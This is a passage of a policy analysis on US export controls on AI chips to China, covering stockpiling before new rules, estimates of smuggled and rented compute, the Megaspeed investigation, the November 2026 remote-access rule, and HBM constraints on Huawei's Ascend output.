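If a company's needs double every year, doubling its stockpile extends its supply by less than a year. That growth rate is realistic for Huawei, since Epoch AI expects its output of Ascend chips to nearly double between 2025 and 2026. Buying ahead can cover a short gap in supply for such a company, but hardly a decade of restrictions.

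This calculation does not apply to machines, because making chips does not use up a lithography machine. As long as the owner can get spare parts and servicing, a stored machine adds to output every year after it is installed. A complete ban on DUV sales in late 2026 might therefore still let CXMT and YMTC expand until about 2029 and keep producing at that level afterwards. For the United States, delaying a restriction on tools is a worse mistake than delaying one on memory.

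### A sudden rule

Buyers expected the H20 restriction of April 2025, but the government gave no grace period. Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (2025) compared this with Nvidia's average quarterly revenue from China the previous year, about $4.27 billion.

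Most of those chips did not arrive before the restriction. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion between the start of its quarter in late January and the licence notice of 9 April. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. Orders had roughly quadrupled, but deliveries were only about a third faster than the previous year's average.

TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured NVIDIA H20 shipments worth billions* (2025), citing Nikkei, reported that the three largest buyers had ordered a million chips for $12 billion, or $12,000 each. At that price, $4.6 billion buys about 380,000 H20s. Chinese companies still gained a useful number of chips, but they would have gained far more if Nvidia had been given until the summer to fill the orders.

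This case differs from the HBM one not only in notice but also in how quickly the supplier could deliver. Samsung was evidently able to ship millions of stacks within weeks, whereas Nvidia could not have delivered $16 billion worth of H20s that quickly. A few weeks of notice matter most when the supplier has plenty of stock or spare capacity.

Early buying mostly brings forward purchases that Chinese companies would have made anyway, so it delays the effect of a restriction without making China better off than it would be under free trade. It may also have caused some waste. AI Frontiers cited media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, and suggested that the controls may have pushed state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons, though it described the evidence for this explanation as weak.

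### Why governments give notice

Sudden restrictions are expensive for sellers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge over the H20 and told investors that the chip had no market outside China, according to AllMind's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. A grace period would have spared Nvidia much of that cost, but only by letting China buy the chips.

Coordinating with allies is harder. The United States routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its tool controls because Japan and the Netherlands have their own. According to Patel and colleagues, those governments often adopt matching controls six months later or never, and in the meantime Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment from Japanese suppliers while American suppliers are shut out. Waiting for everyone to agree would avoid penalising American companies, but the talks may drag on and buyers may hear about them.

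Officials also disagree among themselves. CSIS blamed a slow interagency process for the four months between the HBM leak and the rule, and called the result "attacking without the surprise". Consulting exporters helps BIS learn where a draft would be unworkable, but it also alerts the exporters' customers to the possible rule. When BIS asked for comments on remote access in 2023, it gave users of foreign data centres three years of warning. They could not stockpile rented computing time as they could memory chips, but they could keep any models they trained with it.

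US law does not require most of this delay. BIS can issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Morgan Lewis pointed out about the December 2024 package that Congress can overturn final rules. That gives officials some reason to prepare them carefully, but it does not require a four-week grace period.

BIS moved much faster in November 2026. It issued the remote-access rule on 16 November and put it into effect three days later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). The same rule tightened controls on the factories that make and package chips for Chinese designers. Biren, one of those designers, said it had already replaced the affected parts and services with domestic or in-house ones.

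## Smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad

Chinese companies can stockpile a chip only while it is legal to buy. After that, they can still use advanced American chips by buying smuggled ones or renting time on chips in another country. Both channels tend to grow when the United States cuts legal sales, and both are hard to measure. The central estimates are about 660,000 H100e smuggled and 1 million rented, and either could be off by a factor of about two.

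### Counting the chips that went missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It estimates the total twice, once from evidence about chips leaving the legitimate supply chain outside China (diversion) and once from evidence about the market inside China (resale). Both methods estimate the same total because a smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

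For diversion, they collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up 89% of the alleged compute:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| All others | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department accused several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but other passages in the indictment suggest they believe most of the $2.5 billion worth did.

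The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. According to Bloomberg, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The table's figure of 50,000 is the difference. Megaspeed denies any diversion, and Epoch AI accepts that possibly none of those chips went to China. Courts had not yet ruled on most of the cases in the database when the study came out in April 2026.

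To get from allegations to a total, the researchers had to discount for false reports and failed shipments, and then add the smuggling that nobody noticed:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The researchers assumed that reports are about 80% accurate and made further deductions for individual cases. Their median detection rate of about 25% is little more than an informed guess, drawing on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They argue that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. They give the 90% range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

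They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and works out the total each time. The median result for diversion was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a detection rate of 25%, that median implies that about 132,000 H100e of the alleged compute really reached China (530,000 × 0.25). If that amount stays fixed, the total depends on the detection rate as follows:

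| Detection rate | Smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 50% | 265,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

The total at the top of the table is eight times the total at the bottom. More indictments would not necessarily resolve this difference, because a new case can mean either that there is more smuggling than people thought or that investigators are catching more of it.

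### Counting the sellers in China

The resale estimate doesn't depend on the detection rate, but it relies on other guesses. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. Following an earlier study by the Washington think tank CNAS, Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that users arrange the rest themselves.

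Near the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would handle 120,000 chips a year, and dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000. But the ranges are so wide that the answer could easily be several times higher or lower. Over both years, the simulation produced a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The researchers averaged the two sets of results, giving somewhat more weight to the diversion results because diversion cases come with specific quantities. This produced their main estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

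Averaging the two estimates narrows the range because a high draw for one is often offset by a low draw for the other. This is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but both depend heavily on the same kind of investigative reporting, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. The true range of uncertainty is therefore likely to be somewhat wider than the published one.

Even so, 660,000 H100e is a lot of compute. It is roughly a third of China's total and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time, though only about 3% of the world's total.

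### How the estimates compare

Grunewald and Fist, who wrote the CNAS study, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* combined that figure with its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI compares the three estimates in H100e:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
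| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips people smuggle. CNAS assumed that about 67% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the H100's generation and the rest were older A100s. Epoch AI put that generation's share at 83%, and for 2025 it assumed that about half of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, whose B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

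The three estimates fall within one another's ranges, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and the resale half of the newer study uses the CNAS method. The results are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000 H100e, after the Supermicro charges became public.

### Smuggling during the H20 ban

Smuggling appears to have increased when the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips entered China over the next three months, with the B200 the most popular. One seller accounted for almost $400 million of this. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment also went to China in the first weeks of the ban, though nobody outside the investigation knows how much the two sums overlap. Demand for smuggled chips seemed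 to fall when Washington lifted the ban in July.

Epoch AI converts the Financial Times figure to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Nvidia had delivered about 380,000 H20s in the roughly ten weeks before the ban. Each has 15% of an H100's speed, so together they equal 57,000 H100e. Smuggled chips may therefore have replaced much of the lost arithmetic speed, but they would have replaced less of the H20s' memory, which was the main reason to buy them.

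The ban explains at most part of the increase in smuggled compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled from 2024 to 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose 1.7-fold, from 169,000 to 280,000. The average smuggled chip was 1.8 times as fast as in 2024, mostly because Nvidia was now shipping Blackwell chips in large numbers. Epoch AI also assumed a higher maximum for sales per seller during the months of the ban, so its 2025 total partly reflects that assumption and is not independent evidence of an increase.

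### Why renting was lawful

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent a chip that it could not legally import. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. An export meant sending someone hardware, software code or controlled technology. A customer who sent data to a foreign data centre and got results back received none of these.

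The 2023 round covered shipments to Chinese-owned companies abroad, so a rented data centre generally had to belong to a non-Chinese company. Operators also had to comply with sanctions lists and bans on certain uses. The US government now appears to take a stricter view of some earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster writes that the November 2026 rule contains "contestable" claims about the legal status of past deployments that served Chinese companies.

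### How much compute China rents

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS gave none when it announced its new rule on remote access, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

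ChinaTalk's own estimate for rented computing power is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, which would make renting a larger source than smuggling. It added up likely ranges for known projects, the largest of which is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Others serve Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It then added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based partly on tender documents, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered projects. There is little evidence for the size of that multiplier, as with the detection rate for smuggling.

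People also disagree about what Chinese companies can do with these chips. ChinaTalk thought that delays in sending data over long distances would rule out large training runs. A reader objected that the delays were unlikely to be a barrier, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad probably mattered more. The reader is probably right about the delays, because chips in training exchange data mostly with other chips in the same data centre, and it matters little if the engineer who started the run is in Beijing. BIS evidently agrees that training is possible, since it wrote in the rule, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), that it wanted to hinder Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips.

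Rented chips have some advantages over smuggled ones. They come in large, professionally run clusters that the manufacturer will service. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. The disadvantage of renting is that a data centre operator can cut off a customer, while a chip already in China will keep working until it breaks, regardless of later US restrictions.

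### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed legally rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and American officials suspect that it also illegally diverted chips to China. A legitimate rental business has good reason to import tens of thousands of chips, so the size of Megaspeed's orders alone does not prove that it diverted any.

The investigation has been slow. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police together inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department later took the lead. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months after the inspection.

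Politics may explain part of the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), the listing came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, although the board soon reinstated him.

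Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited only a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. The listing therefore does not establish that any diversion happened. One of the companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

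China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reported that Megaspeed says BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it over six months and found no evidence of violations, and that Nvidia has called the smuggling claims "debunked". CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers Megaspeed shipped to Malaysia. Its prime minister said on 24 November that the investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

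Two years of investigation involving Megaspeed, its supplier and three governments have not publicly settled whether 50,000 chips are missing. If Megaspeed's census accounts for all of them, the total alleged compute in the smuggling database would fall by 39%.

### The rule of November 2026

Under the rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 758 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 come to nearly three times that.

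Morrison Foerster explains several provisions that make the threshold stricter than it looks:

- Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.
- A licence is also necessary if an operator changes how it uses its chips after importing them and begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.
- A supplier can't escape the rule by building American chips into a larger foreign product.

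According to CyberScoop, the rule now requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This gives the United States a way to learn how much compute Chinese companies rent, which ChinaTalk had argued was necessary even if the government did not intend to stop the rentals.

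Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Most earlier rounds of restrictions left China with the chips it had already bought, but under this one it could lose compute that it is using now.

The penalty for continuing to operate without a licence is possible "future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but a much smaller one to an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

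The rule separately requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report them. Stan (2026) adds in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

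The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. This may matter a great deal for ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is the customer for the largest foreign cluster in ChinaTalk's estimate. It is harder for an inspector to check whether a data centre's chips are recommending videos or training a language model than to count them.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which BIS would usually write itself. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the government may still change the text. The House of Representatives has separately passed a bill that would bring remote access under export controls.

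### Does partial enforcement work?

Supporters of the controls can accept that some chips will always get through, because smuggling raises their price. Epoch AI puts the resale price of smuggled chips at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two of its cases, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, and about $50 million worth sold for $103 million. At 1.5 to 2 times the price, a Chinese lab with a fixed budget gets half to two-thirds as many chips. It also goes without Nvidia's support and may have to build a cluster from many small purchases.

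Enforcement may reduce smuggling by more than the share of cases it detects. If smuggling overall is as concentrated as the known cases are, stopping a few large operations would remove most of the supply. The risk of prosecution should also discourage established companies, which have the most to lose and can move the most chips.

There are good reasons to doubt this. A detection rate of 25% means that a quarter of the chips eventually come to light, often after they have reached China, not that the authorities seize a quarter of them. Selling the chips in China is legal, so the United States and its partners can act only outside the country. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges in November 2026 against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, as such servers commonly do, they contained about 7,300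 chips, or less than 3% of the estimated number smuggled in 2025.

A higher price also does little to deter a buyer that has plenty of money and no equivalent legal product. China's largest technology companies were ready to order $16 billion of H20s in one quarter, so they could presumably pay double for fewer, better chips. If China needs only one frontier lab, as CSIS argued, 660,000 H100e would be enough to supply one on the scale of xAI. But someone would have to gather the chips in one place, and they are probably scattered among many owners.

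The cost argument is therefore a fairly convincing reason to expect China to have a smaller share of the world's compute, but a much less convincing one to expect that no Chinese lab can build a frontier model.

Partial enforcement is more likely to work against renting than against smuggling. Large data centres are easy to find, and most of their owners want to keep buying American chips, so even a modest risk of losing their supply could persuade them to drop Chinese customers. But some of those customers would then look for smuggled chips, as they seem to have done when they lost access to the H20. Replacing even a quarter of the rented compute estimated by ChinaTalk would take about 250,000 H100e, roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers supplied in all of 2025.

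## China's own chip production

The United States can at least try to trace smuggled and rented chips, because they come from American designers. It has no direct control over a chip that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and a Chinese data centre buys. It can only restrict what is needed to produce such a chip, including machines, memory, design software and the services of foreign factories. How much compute China can make for itself depends on which of these runs short first.

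### One scarce link sets the output

The parts of an AI chip go together in fixed proportions. Huawei's recent Ascend chips have two logic dies each, so for the versions with HBM:

finished chips = smallest of (good logic dies ÷ 2), (good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages assembled without a fault)

The compute they provide then depends on how fast each chip is and how much of that speed the software manages to use.

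In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that China could build more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies it could print. Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. On those figures, China could double the total by doubling CXMT's HBM output, but it would gain no chips by expanding SMIC's capacity. The Chinese government seems to agree, since in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

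The rounds have acted on different links:

| Link | Main restrictions | China's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV block of 2019; Dutch DUV controls of 2024 | No working EUV production; first domestic DUV machines |
| Logic wafers | Tool controls of October 2022, extended in 2023 and 2024 | SMIC reaches about half of TSMC's transistor density |
| Logic dies from abroad | Foreign direct product rules; factory checks of January 2025 | Stock of TSMC dies running out |
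| HBM | December 2024 | Small output at low yields |
| Packaging | Few limits on the machines that bond dies | A relative strength |
| Software that runs the chips | None directly | Well behind Nvidia's |

### Logic dies

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser, and TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold advantage until 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's best process. The processor was denser than its predecessors but still much less energy-efficient than foreign rivals.

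Huawei can make up for low density by using more silicon, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies usable leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. At that rate, the 910C's two dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, would have a yield of 18%. Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 square millimetres for the chip's successor, the Ascend 950, which would raise the yield to 35%. A wafer then gives about twice as much usable silicon, but each chip is slower. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the American think tank CFR, McGuire noted that the 950 had a lower rated performance than the 910C and suggested that Chinese factories were struggling. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation,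 that many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while SMIC has to make the 950's.

Huawei needs only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity to make its AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which takes 2.1 million good dies. About 140 of these smaller dies fit on a wafer. At a 35% yield, and with a fifth of the packages failing, SMIC would need to process roughly 4,500 wafers a month. If it also made every die for that year's 910Cs, it would need to process about 11,000 in total. Patel and colleagues conservatively expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own plants.

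Some reports from 2026 suggest that logic chips are scarcer. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design ability. SMIC was using 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

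However, that figure covers all of SMIC's processes, most of which are much older. SMIC's revenue is also a poor measure of its AI processor production. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, but the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive said had beaten expectations were power, memory and controller chips. A start-up with low priority at SMIC may well be short of wafers while Huawei is short of memory.

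### Memory

CXMT is an experienced memory maker. It had 10% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). HBM consists of DRAM dies stacked and wired together vertically, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack comes out right 95% of the time, 66% of stacks work, but at 85% only 27% do. These inputs are hypothetical, but the results are close to the yields Reuters gives for an advanced type called HBM3E, which are about 70% at SK Hynix and 20% to 30% at CXMT.

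In testing, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. At the end of October, the company expected to begin limited production within two months. Chinese chipmakers were so short of memory that some were paying several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

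How fast CXMT can expand is the main uncertainty in most forecasts of Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of the number of wafers CXMT starts each month for HBM:

| End of year | HBM wafers started per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese designers take a larger share. A smaller manufacturer, XMC, adds a tenth of CXMT's amount, all for Huawei. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so a wafer started in August doesn't add to that year's output.

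Patel and colleagues reported that after the December 2024 restrictions, CXMT could still buy the best equipment for making HBM's vertical connections from Japanese suppliers, and that Chinese packaging companies were building capacity to stack the memory chips. They argued that well-aimed restrictions could considerably slow CXMT's conversion of ordinary memory lines to HBM. This seems right, at least for equipment that CXMT hasn't already stockpiled.

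### What Huawei will make in 2026

Epoch AI arrived at its median estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 by asking what memory was available for each model. The last column converts the chips at their rated speeds:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Mostly stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
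| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Both versions of the 950 have the same logic dies and about half the H100's 8-bit speed. They differ mainly in memory because they are meant for different stages of answering a prompt. A model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece (decode), which depends more on memory speed, the H20's strength. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where its memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second is less of a limitation. It saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, whose bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second.

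Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is 3.8% of that, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is six to seven times as fast.

The estimate for domestic HBM may be too high. The version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's model uses four HBM stacks, so 240,000 chips need 960,000 working stacks from CXMT and XMC. In late October, CXMT was still preparing for limited HBM3E production, though it could be making more of an older type of HBM than outsiders know. If Huawei produces only half of those 240,000 chips, its total falls by about 60,000 H100e, or 7%.

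Earlier forecasts differed much more on the number of chips than on Huawei's share of compute. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both put Huawei's output at about 800,000. McGuire's main scenario had 400,000, and he called 800,000 "very aggressive". He also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, although SemiAnalysis's own forecast for that year was 805,000. Even in the aggressive scenario, with 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, he calculated that Huawei would produce compute equal to about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The official forecast of 200,000 chips was much too low, but officials who thought Huawei was far behind Nvidia were broadly right.

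Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, that forecast holds only for chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which number 750,000. Huawei has used slower memory in half of its chips, an option that Patel and colleagues had mentioned but considered unsuitable for leading language models.

### From a memory shortage to slow chips

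The stockpiles will run out and smuggling is hard to predict, so Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 that is only about 120,000 H100e. The gap with Nvidia is the product of two smaller gaps:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

Nvidia's output would be roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and roughly 100 times in 2028 (11 × 9). In 2028, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100 equivalents a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

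| Nvidia's advantage (number of times) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| **Total compute** | **about 200** | **about 100** |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71** | **32** |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT and XMC start from very little and expand quickly, with better yields. Meanwhile, Nvidia gets more compute out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, to perform 38 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second with about 256 gigabytes of memory, or 148 trillion per gigabyte. Huawei's Ascend 960DT should perform about 4 quadrillion with 288 gigabytes, or 14 trillion per gigabyte. More HBM therefore helps Huawei less and less unless the company can also pair it with faster logic, which requires better manufacturing processes, more silicon in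 each package, or both.

The Rubin Ultra's specifications are uncertain, and reports of its memory range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If Nvidia doubled the memory in each chip without making the chips faster, it could make only half as many from the same memory supply, and the compute gap in 2028 would be about 50. Epoch AI considers any gap under 20 unlikely because that is outside its confidence intervals.

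Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in computing power. Its 950DT has half the 8-bit speed of an H100 but slightly more bandwidth. With domestic HBM alone, Huawei would ship 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% of Nvidia's compute. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic throughout the industry, so being three or four years behind leaves Huawei with a smaller gap in bandwidth. Epoch AI also estimates that a 950DT, at an assumed $20,000, gives about as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. China's shortage may therefore be less severe for serving existing models to users than for training new ones.

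### Huawei's faster roadmap

Huawei published a three-year plan for its Ascend chips in September 2025, and a year later it brought part of it forward. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The whole 960 series was originally due in the fourth quarter.

| Chip | Planned release | 4-bit speed (quadrillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
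|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | about 4 | 9.6 |
| 970 | 2028 | about 8 | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | about 16 | Not announced |

Epoch AI and McGuire both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, because Nvidia's Rubin would be competing with the 950. If the 960DT arrives on time and doubles the 950's speed, Nvidia's chip would be about nine times as fast. The 960DT would still be only about as fast as an H100 at 8-bit calculations.

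An earlier launch may not increase Huawei's total compute while HBM is scarce. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT, but the chip is only twice as fast, so each gigabyte of HBM supports a third less compute and Huawei would have fewer, though better, chips. Huawei acknowledged the shortage at the same event, saying that supply could not keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

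Huawei also can't rely on improvements in SMIC's manufacturing process for most of the extra speed. The 950 and 960 use the same process, and the 970's is probably only 20% denser. Epoch AI concludes that most of the planned improvement has to come from larger dies and more dies in each package. Every addition makes the package more likely to fail, and a failed package wastes all the good dies and memory inside it.

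### What could prove the forecast wrong

**Larger linked systems.** Huawei tries to compensate for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its largest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's Rubin system links 72 in a single rack. On paper, the SuperPoD is about 6.5 times as fast as the rack, with 114 times as many chips. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide that for thousands of chips, so data going to a distant chip has to travel over shared connections that may be congested.

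This design suits the many large models that consist of numerous "experts", only a few of which handle any given piece of text. Spreading the experts over many chips means that each chip has less to store, and Huawei reports that the messages between chips are mostly tiny. But Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well a full SuperPoD performs.

Linking chips together also doesn't increase the supply of them. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 950 SuperPoDs (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). At full size, these would contain over 8 million chips, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year. Even with 1,024 chips each, the size of the machine Huawei exhibited in July, they would use nearly all the 950s it should make in 2026. Many of these systems are presumably much smaller.

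**Better software.** Developers program Huawei's Ascend chips with CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, although it is about 80% as fast according to its specifications. If better software raised its performance to that 80%, each 910C would do about a third more work.

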